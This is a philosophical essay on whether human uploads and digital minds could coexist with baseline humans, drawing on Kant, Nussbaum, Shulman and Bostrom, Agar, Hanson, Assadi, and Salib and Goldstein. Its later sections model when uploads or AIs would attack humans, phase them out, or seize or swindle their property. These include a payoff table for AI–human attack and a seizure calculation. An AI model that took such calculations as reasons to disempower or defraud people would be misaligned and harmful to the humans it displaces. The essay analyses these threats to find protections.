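Immanuel Kant held that persons deserve respect regardless of their power. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that persons have a dignity that cannot be exchanged for anything, and that nobody may treat them merely as a means. He thought the moral law applied to every rational being, human or not. It would therefore bind and protect uploads, as it does baseline humans.

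Under Kant's test, fast and slow thinkers have equal standing. The people of the town can understand an offer, make a promise and ask whether a bargain is fair. An upload who does these things a thousand times faster is no more a person than they are. Taking the town's electricity because nobody can stop her is as wrong as taking it from another upload. Kant would also have condemned the kindly spaceship crew. In a 1793 essay, he wrote that a government that treats its subjects like children who can't judge what is good for them is the greatest despotism imaginable.

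People who accept the bargain view will ask why a powerful upload should care about people who have nothing to offer her. Kant answers that ignoring them would be against reason, whereas Gauthier holds that it would not be irrational. Philosophers still disagree about whether Kant's argument works. Even if it does, it shows only that the upload ought to respect the town, not that she will. Kant thought that law could keep order even in a selfish "nation of devils", but he did not base the duty to respect persons on that.

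Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) covers people who might fail Kant's test as well as people who can't bargain. She objects that social contract theories, from Hobbes to Rawls, assume an agreement between equals, which in Limongi's summary leaves out animals, people with disabilities and nations without resources. She thinks these theories confuse the people who draw up the principles of justice with the people the principles are for. Someone with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to help draw up the principles, but she can still be one of the people they protect. Baier makes a similar point about children.

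Nussbaum's alternative is a list of things that everyone is entitled to be able to do, whether or not they contribute anything in return. The list includes living a life of normal length, holding property and taking part in political decisions, which is almost exactly what baseline humans would need to coexist with uploads. Her argument would hold even if uploads came to see human reasoning as we see a small child's. But someone has to enforce the entitlements. Nussbaum expects people to support them partly out of concern for others, so humans would have to hope that uploads kept that concern.

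### What uploads would need on each view

If morality is a bargain for mutual advantage, human morality would stop protecting baseline humans once uploads neither needed nor feared them. An upload could then take everything they had without breaking any rule that bound her. Coexistence would therefore need a moral basis beyond mutual advantage, such as caring about humans for their own sake. That would be a change from the values Gauthier gives his rational bargainers, but it might not be much of a change from the values of actual humans, many of whom look after people who will never repay them. Uploads might only need to reliably extend the concern that most people feel for a few to all baseline humans.

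If Baier, Kant or Nussbaum is right about what the strong owe the weak, human morality already has the rules needed to protect people who haven't been uploaded. Uploads would still need new rules for copies and fast trading, but an upload who robbed ordinary humans would be breaking a rule she had known since childhood. The problem would then be getting uploads to follow the rules they already have, which would take stronger restraint or better enforcement.

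Cruise's interdependence view falls in between. On this view, justice would protect humans as long as uploads needed them. After that, humans would depend on moral obligations that might be strict but would not give them rights.

Most people's moral judgements count against the bargain theories. Robbing somebody helpless seems worse than robbing somebody who can fight back, and Cruise reports that many critics think great inequality makes justice more urgent. A bargain theorist could reply that we formed these judgements in societies where helpless people usually had strong relatives or neighbours, so it was in others' interest to leave them alone. This may explain how the judgements arose, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also suggests that uploads might gradually stop making them if they no longer benefited from protecting humans.

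It would therefore matter which theory uploads believed, as well as which was true. An upload who thought she owed humans justice, and feared giving in to temptation, might welcome a court that could stop her, while one who had honestly concluded that she owed them nothing might vote to close it.

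## How uploads with human values could still decide against humans

An upload could care about every human life, want nothing for herself, and still conclude that humans should give up their electricity if she believed it could do far more good for somebody else. Donors reason similarly when they pick the charity that saves the most lives for their money, and we don't usually call them corrupt.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising total happiness would require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom avoid the word "monster" because it could insult beings who simply have great needs or very good lives. A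 being's welfare efficiency is the amount of well-being it gets from given resources.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Several would require a redesigned mind, such as one that never gets bored with its pleasures or one that wants only to have a red button pressed. An upload who kept her human mind would still have three advantages, because she could copy herself, live on few resources and run fast. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which adds up to 120 months of digital life.

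Speed matters for a different reason, because it lets an upload who already exists use much more energy. The cost of hardware rises almost in proportion to speed, at least at first, so one upload at double speed gets about as much life from a given amount of energy as two uploads at normal speed. Some people think we have duties only to those who exist and no duty to create anyone new. They would find it easier to refuse electricity for new copies than to refuse it to an existing upload who wanted to live through a thousand years within the next twelve months.

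### One human or a hundred uploads

Suppose the same energy can keep either one human or 100 uploads alive for a year, and that all of them would be equally well off. If each year of life counts as one unit of welfare, keeping the uploads alive produces 100 times as much welfare as keeping the human alive, even though no upload's life counts for more than the human's.

The uploads might decide to give extra weight to humans who already exist. The human then keeps the energy only if that weight exceeds 100. If better hardware lets the same energy support 10,000 uploads, the weight must exceed 10,000. A right that may not be traded off would instead forbid taking the human's energy, however many uploads could use it. The table shows who gets the energy under each approach.

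| Uploads the energy could support | No extra weight | Human welfare counts 1,000 times | Right that may not be traded off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Uploads | Human | Human |
| 10,000 | Uploads | Uploads | Human |

Even a weight of 1,000 might not protect humans for long. If the number of uploads that the energy could support doubled every two years, it would pass 1,000 in less than seven years and reach 10,000 in about thirteen. Humans would then lose their protection even though no upload had changed her values.

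A very large weight is also hard to defend, because it would mean that one human mattered more than thousands of people who also had human minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and a weight of 10,000 does sound like one. The right does not imply that anyone is worth more than anyone else. A healthy person may keep both her kidneys even if two strangers will die without them, and nobody infers that she matters more than they do. Uploads could have the same right against humans.

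### How far ordinary morality would go

Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, which aims only to maximize total welfare, we ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. Few humans accept such a view, but some writers on digital minds suspect that even uploads with common-sense morality might phase humans out if uploads could produce enough additional welfare from the same resources. These writers compare humans to an imaginary group of people who could live good lives only at a cost of a trillion dollars. The rest of society would help the group up to a point, and might then humanely decide that there should be no more people like them.

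The comparison is plausible for aid. Public health services already refuse to pay for some treatments because they cost too much for the good they do. But refusing to give a group a trillion dollars is different from taking what it already has, and baseline humans would initially own the land and the power stations. Shulman and Bostrom note that theories based on duties and rights often treat giving away your own possessions as admirable but optional, and forbid giving away other people's.

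Humans who lived on public payments would be less secure. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 humans just enough to live on, and 99,000 uploads then become eligible, each needing a hundredth of what a human needs. If the fund pays everyone equally, a year's payment will cover an upload's living costs for the whole year but a human's for less than four days. Humans would do even worse if the fund spent its money wherever it would buy the most life, which Shulman and Bostrom say could mean giving a digital mind a year of life instead of giving a human a day. Uploads who voted for either scheme could honestly say that they were only refusing to discriminate.

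As with voting, limits on copying would prevent most of the harm. To test whether such limits are fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would issue permits or make parents put up money in advance for each child. If those rules would be fair to humans, similar limits should be fair to uploads.

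Uploads could phase humans out without killing anybody, breaking a promise or telling a lie. If they kept every living human comfortable but allowed no more births, coexistence would end in little more than a century. Most people today would probably find this abhorrent, but the uploads might see it as a kind way to free resources for many more good lives.

### Why uploads might spare humans

If uploads spread beyond Earth, supporting all of humanity might take less than a ten-millionth of their resources, so they might not mind doing it. But someone who judges outcomes by total welfare would consider how many lives those resources could support, and even a tiny share could support many. If the energy that supports one human could support 100 uploads, the energy that supports eight billion humans could support 800 billion uploads.

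Abundance still makes it much easier to agree on a compromise, such as leaving humans 0.01 percent of all resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a strict utilitarian would lose only about one part in ten thousand by it. Before anyone knew who would end up in control, both sides would have good reason to accept such a deal, partly because their own moral theory might be wrong. But once the uploads were in control, they could break the deal and take the last 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom think preventing this is harder than finding a division that suits everyone.

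Family feeling could protect humans too. People spend large sums looking after their grandparents without asking whether a stranger would benefit more from the money. Many baseline humans would be relatives of the first generation of uploads, but later copies might feel only the faint attachment to them that we have to distant ancestors. Uploads might also value humans as we value rare species, but people who want to save a species are often content with a few thousand animals in a reserve, and humans kept that way would have lost their say over their own affairs.

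These feelings would make uploads willing to give up more for humans, like the extra weight in the example, but a large enough gap in welfare efficiency could outweigh them. Respect can work differently, because an upload who respects humans asks whether they agree to a plan. If they refuse, she doesn't take their electricity just because more uploads could now use it.

A habit of following norms might have the same effect. Some countries keep a royal family at considerable expense without voting each year on whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Uploads might leave human property alone in the same way, whether or not secure property also benefited them. This would protect humans only if uploads treated the norm as settled, rather than weighing it against welfare again every time hardware improved.

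### Separate jurisdictions

Another proposal is to give humans and uploads separate territories. In one version, humans govern Earth and digital minds govern the rest of the reachable universe. Digital minds could visit Earth, and work or trade there under some restrictions, but could not vote or hold power on it. They would have full political rights in their own territory.

If uploads left Earth to humans, they could make as many copies as they liked in their own territory without outvoting humans or draining a human welfare fund. They would give up very little, since Earth is a tiny part of the universe.

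The first uploads, however, could not make use of "the rest of the universe", because they would run on computers on Earth. Many of them would have been citizens of human countries until they were uploaded. Taking away their vote and assigning them a country in space would be hard to reconcile with the principle, which Shulman and Bostrom endorse, that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of. A territory on Earth, such as a city or a group of islands, would be more realistic, but uploads and humans would then compete for the same energy.

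Separate territories would also work only if uploads respected the borders. Supporters of the idea point out that the United States doesn't invade Canada, although it could. But suppose a small, peaceful nation were using trillions of dollars' worth of resources per person while millions of people elsewhere went without food. Some decent people would favour pressing that nation to share, and a few would favour taking the resources by force. Earth could look like that nation to uploads. Separate territories would protect humans best if uploads considered human independence a right and the inefficiency of human life none of their business.

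### Whether upgraded uploads could matter more

In all these examples, an upload's welfare counts the same as a human's. Some philosophers think greatly enhanced beings might have higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-patient". If an upload were one, her pain might count for more than equally bad human pain.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than "mere persons" like us, are possible but that we should not create them. He assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat mere persons exactly as they deserve, but he worries that we might deserve much less once post-persons existed.

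Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that personhood is a threshold. As Agar explains Buchanan's view, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them. A brilliant judge does these things better than a muddled one, but both are persons and have the same moral status. So enhancing a person would produce a more capable person with the same status. Buchanan also thought it significant that nobody could describe a higher threshold.

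Agar replies that a threshold may have another one above it. A language school's intermediate class includes students with a wide range of ability, and those who make moderate progress stay in it, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. He also thinks we should expect to be unable to describe a higher threshold. If it depended on a kind of reasoning that we lacked, anyone who understood that reasoning well enough to describe it would already be capable of it. Agar therefore proposes that we defer to sincere beings with much better minds, as mathematics students defer to better mathematicians.

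Agar predicts what better minds would conclude by extrapolating from three cases: rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since reasoning could improve without limit, he thinks there is probably at least one level above ours. This is a guess, and he admits that it has the weaknesses of any argument from so few cases. His proposal to defer to better minds is more troubling, because upgraded uploads would be judging their own claim to a higher status. If humans can't understand the reasons for that status, they can't tell whether the uploads are claiming it honestly or because it benefits them.

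Agar then asks what higher status would permit. He cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that even persons may be sacrificed in a "supreme emergency", as when a few nuclear plant workers must die to save a town. In such an emergency, post-persons might sacrifice mere persons first. But emergencies are rare, and Agar worries more about "supreme opportunities", in which someone is sacrificed for a large benefit. We don't allow lethal experiments on people, however useful they might be, but we do allow them on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar suspects that persons are exempt because nothing now ranks above them. If so, the exemption would end when post-persons arrived. An upload has no body to fall ill, but she might find human brains very useful for research on her own mind, which is modelled on one.

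Much of this would not apply to an ordinary upload. She may have a hundred copies and think a thousand times faster than she used to, but she reasons in the same way, so she remains what Agar calls a mere person. Only a radical upgrade might change that. A ban on radical upgrades would therefore address Agar's worry, but an upload who needed few resources to live would still have just as strong a claim to the town's electricity.

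Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but doubts that creating them would be wrong. He points out that although monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, humans often mistreat monkeys. Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so our record with monkeys is a poor guide to how they would affect humans. If morality required post-persons to compensate humans fully for any harm, humans might be no worse off.

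Douglas also thinks the harm could be justified even if humans lost. He imagines a world that contains all of today's animals but no persons, and asks whether a godlike observer may add persons to it. The animals would suffer as a result, but the new persons would often have rich lives, and it isn't obvious that adding them would be wrong. If humans could become post-persons, they would gain protection as well. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he adds that the overall distribution of protection from permissible harm need not be worse just because unenhanced humans have less of it.

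Another reply, *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), also objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons. The objection is fair if the question is whether post-persons should exist. It matters less for coexistence, which fails if humans lose their lives or property, even if others gain more. Douglas shows that a world with post-persons could be better overall, but baseline humans might have no secure place in it.

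Humans could lose their political rights more easily than their lives. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) observes that adults run political systems too complex for children and some cognitively disabled people to take part in, and most of us think this is permissible. Greatly enhanced beings might claim the same right to build institutions that ordinary humans couldn't understand. Douglas counts this as a possible harm of enhancement, though not one that obviously outweighs every benefit. Uploads who made this argument would be relying on a view that most humans already hold.

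There is no agreement even on whether enhancement would raise or lower moral status. Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ours. One could also drop the idea of levels and say that every being who can feel has moral status, while differences in their interests justify some differences in treatment. That would remove Agar's problem, but uploads could still do more than humans with the same energy.

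### Whether a firm right would be a new morality

Many humans already believe in a right that doesn't depend on how clever or productive somebody is. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers people whose mental capacities are no higher than those of the most developed animals. He says most of us would allow doctors to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody in our society suggests killing one of these people for their organs, even to save several others. Most people also think society should spend significant sums to keep them alive, even if they have no living relatives.

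An upload who kept this attitude and applied it to baseline humans would not need different values. She would see that humans use energy inefficiently and think slowly, but would not treat either fact as a reason to take what they have. In the example of the 10,000 uploads, she would leave the energy with the human.

But an upload might abandon this attitude if she examined it closely. McMahan thinks nobody has explained why humans with such limited capacities should have this protection when chimpanzees with similar capacities don't. With centuries to think, she might notice the inconsistency and resolve it by protecting chimpanzees too, or by protecting neither. If she decided that the protection had always been based on kinship, she might come to feel more kinship with other uploads than with baseline humans. Humans would be safer if she had never thought of the protection as a privilege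 of her own group.

Most people also think rights have limits. Someone who would never take a stranger's organs may still accept the deaths of the plant workers to save a town. If so, 10,000 uploads who merely wanted to exist, or to live faster, would have no claim on a human's energy, but 10,000 who were about to die without it might. Uploads could cause such an emergency by making more copies than their own power supply could run. A firm right would therefore work much better alongside a new rule that nobody may make a copy without first securing the energy to keep it alive. Then uploads might have a claim on a human's energy only in an emergency they had not caused, such as a power station failure.

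## Models of self-interest: coexistence through law and property

A firm right protects baseline humans only if uploads believe in it. Some writers think humans should worry less about what uploads believe and more about the law both groups live under. People who don't care about each other can share a country for generations if each is better off keeping the peace.

Kant applied this idea to an extreme case, a nation of devils, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought the devils could form a state as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him from the others but would secretly like to exempt himself. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they meant no harm. James Madison reasoned similarly in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), which defended the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government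 would be necessary," he wrote. Since they aren't, he wanted to give officials the means and the motive to resist one another's ambitions.

Dearnaley looked for something good enough to be trusted with great power. Kant and Madison proposed governing self-interested people through laws and institutions that don't depend on such goodness, but neither had to consider people who could make a thousand copies of themselves.

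### Hanson on law and values

Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to artificial minds in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, and most wanted ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. A group of experts he met that week was more accepting of powerful robots, but most insisted that the robots have the right values.

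Hanson thinks both groups were looking for the wrong thing. He would judge artificial minds by the standards of someone who has to move abroad. She wants a country where she can sell her skills, buy what she likes cheaply and not fear for her life or property. She doesn't look for weak and sickly inhabitants or study surveys of their values. A retiree cares less about selling her skills but just as much about theft. While artificial minds are roughly as capable as humans, humans should want them as productive, law-abiding partners. Once they are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees in a foreign country, and will mostly need the artificial minds to respect their property.

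He adds the important condition that the robots should settle their quarrels with one another under the same law that governs their quarrels with humans. It would then be hard for them to weaken humans' legal protection without weakening their own.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson argued that modern peace between distant strangers depends much less on empathy or similarity than on their ability to make commitments and monitor each other. He advised humans and artificial minds to live among each other, so that many alliances would include both, and to avoid institutions that formally treat them differently. He didn't claim this would rule out war and theft, which still happen between humans.

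He also pointed out that similar values can make some conflicts worse. If you want a house with a view of the sea, a rich neighbour may outbid you if she shares your taste, but not if she prefers mountains. An upload would begin with human tastes, and might want the house she used to live in.

### Humans as retirees

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a scenario in which copying uploads, which he calls "ems", drives wages down to little more than the cost of running an em, so humans can't earn a living by working. But humans start out owning everything the new economy grows from, including real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. Hanson hopes they can live on the proceeds, like retirees.

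He expects humans' share of wealth to fall while their total wealth rises fast. Suppose, for illustration, that humans start with half of all wealth, that the economy doubles every month and that human property doubles every two months. After a year, humans would be 64 times as rich but own less than 1 percent of all wealth.

Hanson gives two reasons why people today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the stability of the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and most working people have personal ties to someone who is retired. He acknowledges that workers expect to retire one day, while ems don't expect to become biological humans, but he argues that ems would retire too. He thinks a mind grows inflexible after a few centuries and can no longer compete with younger ones, so an old em would run slowly and live cheaply on its savings.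 A law that let the fast and productive rob the slow and idle would therefore threaten retired ems as well as humans. Still, an em at the start of its career might not worry much about such a law, because its own retirement would be centuries away.

The hope extends only to humans who own something. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017), a review of Hanson's book, quotes it as saying that everyone else is "likely to starve". A legal system could therefore enforce every property right while millions of people died, which would not be coexistence. Hanson advises people to diversify their assets away from wages, but that is little use to people who have none. If property is to keep humans alive, somebody would have to make sure that every human had enough of it before wages collapsed.

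Property doesn't guarantee humans a say over their own affairs either. Hanson thinks that one vote per upload would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. If uploads applied such a scheme to humans as well, a human's vote would count a thousandth as much as that of an upload running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson warned in 2009 that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law that protected everyone else.

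### Why seizing one group's property might threaten everyone

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the fullest account of why powerful beings might leave human property alone. Assadi begins with Alaska, whose wealth he estimates at roughly a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but more because everyone else would then fear losing their property too. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

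Assadi's main historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russia's factories and much of its farm produce between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from the people running them, whereas uploads would be taking shares and land from humans who no longer did any of the work.

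Filan pressed Assadi on this point, suggesting that if humans produced nothing, AIs could distinguish the useful from the useless and rob only the useless. Assadi replied by imagining three grades of AI, the weakest of which still does some useful work. The weakest AIs would know that progress would one day make them useless too, so they would have good reason to oppose a rule that let others take the property of the useless. Even AIs that felt sure they would never become useless might hesitate to support such a rule, since those that feared obsolescence could strike or demand higher wages.

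Filan also pointed out that an AI that destroyed weaker AIs could run copies of itself on their computers, a temptation that human conquerors have never had. Assadi answered that computers are easier to break than land, so the intended victims could threaten to destroy the hardware first. But he and Filan agreed that it was an open question how well owners would protect valuable machines.

Assadi says his argument fails if the strong can switch to a system of property that suits them better, and he names three. One superintelligent being might own everything and so not need anybody's trust. A group with superhuman coordination might restrict property to its own members. Or AIs might agree that only AIs can own things. He thinks these are less likely if AIs develop gradually and in great variety, and work alongside humans in the same firms. The danger is greatest when a very powerful and sharply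 separate society suddenly meets a weaker one, as in some colonial conquests.

### The conflict game

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) models humans and AIs as two players who each either attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack might mean switching the AIs off or retraining them. An attack by either side is meant to disable the other permanently, since a half-defeated enemy could strike back. The payoffs matter only relative to one another.

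| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Whatever humans do, AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

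Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs can make many small trades that courts can enforce. A peace treaty between the two sides wouldn't solve the problem, because if one of them broke it and won, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein use a single sale as an example. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so cautious people don't trade and each gets only 1. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating leaves both with 2. An honest sale gives them 3 each, so the buyer does better by being honest and both sides gain from every sale.

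An attack would end this trade, so peace becomes more valuable as the expected trade grows. Suppose trade adds 500 a year to each side's payoff. After four years of peace, each side has 3,000 + 4 × 500 = 5,000, as much as it could have got by attacking a peaceful neighbour. If both sides expect to trade for longer than that, neither wants to attack first.

War is still a stable outcome alongside peace in this version of the game. If either side expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. Salib and Goldstein recognise a related danger, that the stronger side may want to strike before the other overtakes it. Humans might be in that position when the first uploads appear. Trade gives humans more to lose by striking, but they also have to believe that uploads will keep trading with them once uploads are stronger.

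Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, for whom all-out conflict with humans would be risky. AIs that could win without risk might not need to trade, although Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for a long time. Even if AIs were better than humans at everything, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by paying humans to do less important jobs. Hanson expects uploads to be cheap enough to undercut human workers. Assadi's argument doesn't require humans to work, because in his version they live entirely on what they own.

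### What carries over to uploads

Assadi, Salib and Goldstein's argument about AIs does not depend on the AIs liking humans or sharing their goals, so it should also work for uploads who start out with human sympathies. Uploads would also have a stake in the existing order from the beginning, because they could already have savings, professional licences and grandchildren. They would also know how courts work.

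This advantage would vanish if humans treated uploads as property. Hanson's students recommended much the same thing when they wanted to strip their own professor of his rights for becoming a robot. Assadi warns that enslaved AIs would see humans as a single enemy, and points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. On this account, giving uploads rights is one of the easiest ways for humans to protect themselves.

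Uploads might also have more reason than AIs to worry that newer minds will take their property. Filan suspects that uploaded brains would be harder to upgrade than AIs, since engineers could design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while an uploaded brain's structure would have evolved. If so, an early upload could expect newer minds to overtake her, and would want strong property rights in place before they did.

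Other parts of the argument fit uploads badly. Assadi hopes that property rights would push companies to build AIs that willingly pay back the cost of making them, but nobody designs what an upload wants. His AIs also weigh gains and losses coolly, whereas uploads could be proud, resentful or contemptuous. The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Hanson on Econlib (2016), thought that robot-like minds would leave human property alone but that psychologically human ems would probably do terrible things. People sometimes ruin themselves to hurt somebody they hate, and a model of self-interest doesn't account for that.

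Speed weakens the trading argument in particular. Suppose an upload values a benefit 1 percent less for each year she has to wait for it, as she experiences time. If she runs at human speed, trade that brings in 500 a year forever is worth about 50,000 to her now. If she runs a thousand times faster, she lives through a thousand years between annual payments from her human partners, and the same trade is worth only about 50. Peace, including this trade, is then worth 3,050 to her, less than the 5,000 a successful attack is worth. She would have to be about forty times more patient for peace to be worth more.

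### A model of seizure

Assadi's argument does not rely on trade with humans, so it may suit fast uploads better. Suppose uploads own 99 percent of all wealth and humans own 1 percent. If uploads seize all human property, they gain G, which is 1 percent of all wealth. But the seizure may also destroy their own confidence in property rights, causing a collapse that costs them L. If *p* is the chance of that collapse, its expected cost is *p* × L. Uploads who care only about wealth do better by leaving humans alone whenever this cost is greater than G.

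| What uploads would lose in a collapse | L | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| All of their wealth | 99 | about 1 percent |
| Half of it | 49.5 | about 2 percent |
| A tenth of it | 9.9 | about 10 percent |
| A hundredth of it | 0.99 | no value of *p* is high enough |

If uploads would lose everything in a collapse, even a slight risk of one should stop them. If they would lose a tenth of their wealth, only a risk of more than one in ten should stop them. If they would lose only a hundredth, they gain overall even if a collapse is certain. An upload who wanted the energy only for new lives could do the same calculation in lives instead of wealth and get the same answer.

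In this model, humans are safer when they own a smaller share of total wealth. If humans own 0.1 percent and uploads would lose a tenth of their own wealth in a collapse, a collapse risk of about 1 percent is enough to deter uploads from seizing human property. If humans own 10 percent, uploads would gain 10 percent of all wealth by seizing it and lose at most 9 percent, so nothing in the model deters them. The most dangerous time could therefore come early, when uploads are strong enough to seize human property but the human share has not yet shrunk. In the example where human property doubles every two months, that period might last less than a calendar year, but an upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as centuries.

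The table also treats uploads as if they decided together. A gang might hold only a thousandth of the uploads' wealth, or 0.099. If it took everything humans own, it would gain 1, about ten times its fortune. A total collapse would cost it only 0.099, so even certain ruin would not deter it. Other uploads would bear nearly all the risk and get none of the loot, so they would have a strong reason to stop the gang. Their self-interest can protect humans, but only if they act on it through police and courts.

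### When humans become a separate class

Whether uploads gain from a seizure depends on *p*, which depends on what they think the seizure means for them. *p* is the chance that uploads take fright multiplied by the chance that their fear then causes a collapse. Suppose that frightened uploads cause a collapse 40 percent of the time. If a government seized the property of 1 percent of owners at random, every upload would take fright, and *p* would be 40 percent. Now suppose the government seizes only the property of biological humans and declares that nobody may ever seize an upload's property. If there is only a 2 percent chance that uploads take fright, *p* falls to 0.8 percent, and uploads would expect to gain from the seizure even if they would lose everything they have in a collapse.

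Much therefore depends on whether uploads believe that the seizures will stop with humans. They would have some reason to believe it, because no upload expects to become a baseline human, whereas workers who live long enough become retirees. In *Retiring Humans*, a short post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson remarked that many people find it hard to see any reason besides empathy for respecting retirees' property. A reader answered that robots might well coordinate to kill off humans, because the difference between the two groups gives robots a clear line to organise around, one with no close equivalent in present societies.

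Assadi doubts that uploads or AIs would choose this line. Societies can divide in countless ways, most of which never lead to war, and he sees no reason why all AIs should end up on one side. Madison similarly thought minorities were safer in a large society with many competing interests, because a majority would rarely share a single motive. Uploads could differ by city, trade, religion and speed, and slow uploads might have more in common with humans than with fast uploads.

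Copies of one person are the exception. Hanson expects them to trust one another more than members of a human family do, though he and Carl Shulman disagree about how far such groups would go. A group whose members already share everything doesn't need property law to keep them honest. If it can also do without trading partners, it would lose very little in a collapse, so *L* shrinks along with *p*. Such a group fits Assadi's case of superhuman coordination, and uploads could create one just by copying themselves.

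Hanson's advice to live mixed together is a way to keep *p* high. If a human and her upload jointly own a house, nobody can seize the human's half without harming the upload. If humans and uploads hold shares in the same pension fund, the authorities would have to break open the fund to rob the humans, and every upload with a pension would notice. But in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson forecast that uploads would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. The separate territories that some writers propose would divide the two groups even more sharply. They would spare humans some quarrels over votes and electricity, but would also make it easier for uploads to rob humans without frightening other uploads.

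### Losing property without a seizure

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about Hanson's book, calls the idea that humans could live on investments too optimistic. It argues that very clever uploads should be able to find a way to take all the income, and that humans would then go extinct unless uploads chose to give them welfare. Baum suggests in his review that uploads might trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth.

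Trickery is harder for Hanson's view to deal with than threats, which would at least look like robbery and might worry other uploads. An upload who sells a human a bad investment leaves the law of property intact, and other uploads, too shrewd to fall for the same offer, have no reason to feel threatened. If bad bargains cost humans 5 percent of their wealth each year, and nothing replaced it, they would lose half of it in under fourteen years.

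The sociologist Steve Fuller raised a related worry, that ems might come to treat humans as humans treat other animals. Hanson replied that he imagined the two groups sharing the same financial, legal and political institutions, as retirees and workers do now. He conceded that, if enough changed, ems could eventually see humans more as we see animals, even if both could speak the same language. He was more concerned about what would follow the age of em, which he thinks may last only a year or two.

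Shared institutions are a reasonable answer to the fear that uploads would suddenly seize humans' wealth, but a much weaker answer to the fear that they would trick humans out of it. Swindlers already target retired people under laws that apply equally to everyone. Humans could defend themselves by hiring uploads to manage their money, as people now hire lawyers and trustees, and competition among honest managers would help. They could also put their wealth in funds that owners cannot sell quickly, or ask for laws that cancel grossly unfair bargains between fast and slow minds. But such laws would treat humans and uploads differently, and Hanson wanted as few laws like that as possible because they remind everyone that humans are a separate class. Humans may not be able to get the full benefit of both equal treatment and special protection.

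### The morality that law still needs

Under this view, most uploads would not need unusual virtue. They could be indifferent to humans, as long as they paid their debts, kept their contracts and reported a burglary when they saw one. Many people already do this, partly from habit and even when nobody is watching, without thinking of themselves as especially good. Uploads who lost this habit and obeyed the law only when it benefited them would have to recalculate *p* at every opportunity to break it, and a single mistake could ruin humans.

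Uploads with a voting majority could take humans' property without breaking the law, by changing it. In Assadi's example, the other 49 states would rob Alaska by amending the constitution, and everyone involved could claim to be law-abiding. Uploads would therefore have to refuse to pass laws that stripped one group of its property, as well as obey existing ones. Self-interest supports this refusal while uploads fear that they could be the next group targeted. Once they feel safe, it has to come from a belief that the law should protect humans and uploads alike. This is an ordinary moral belief, but people have often applied it only to their own group.

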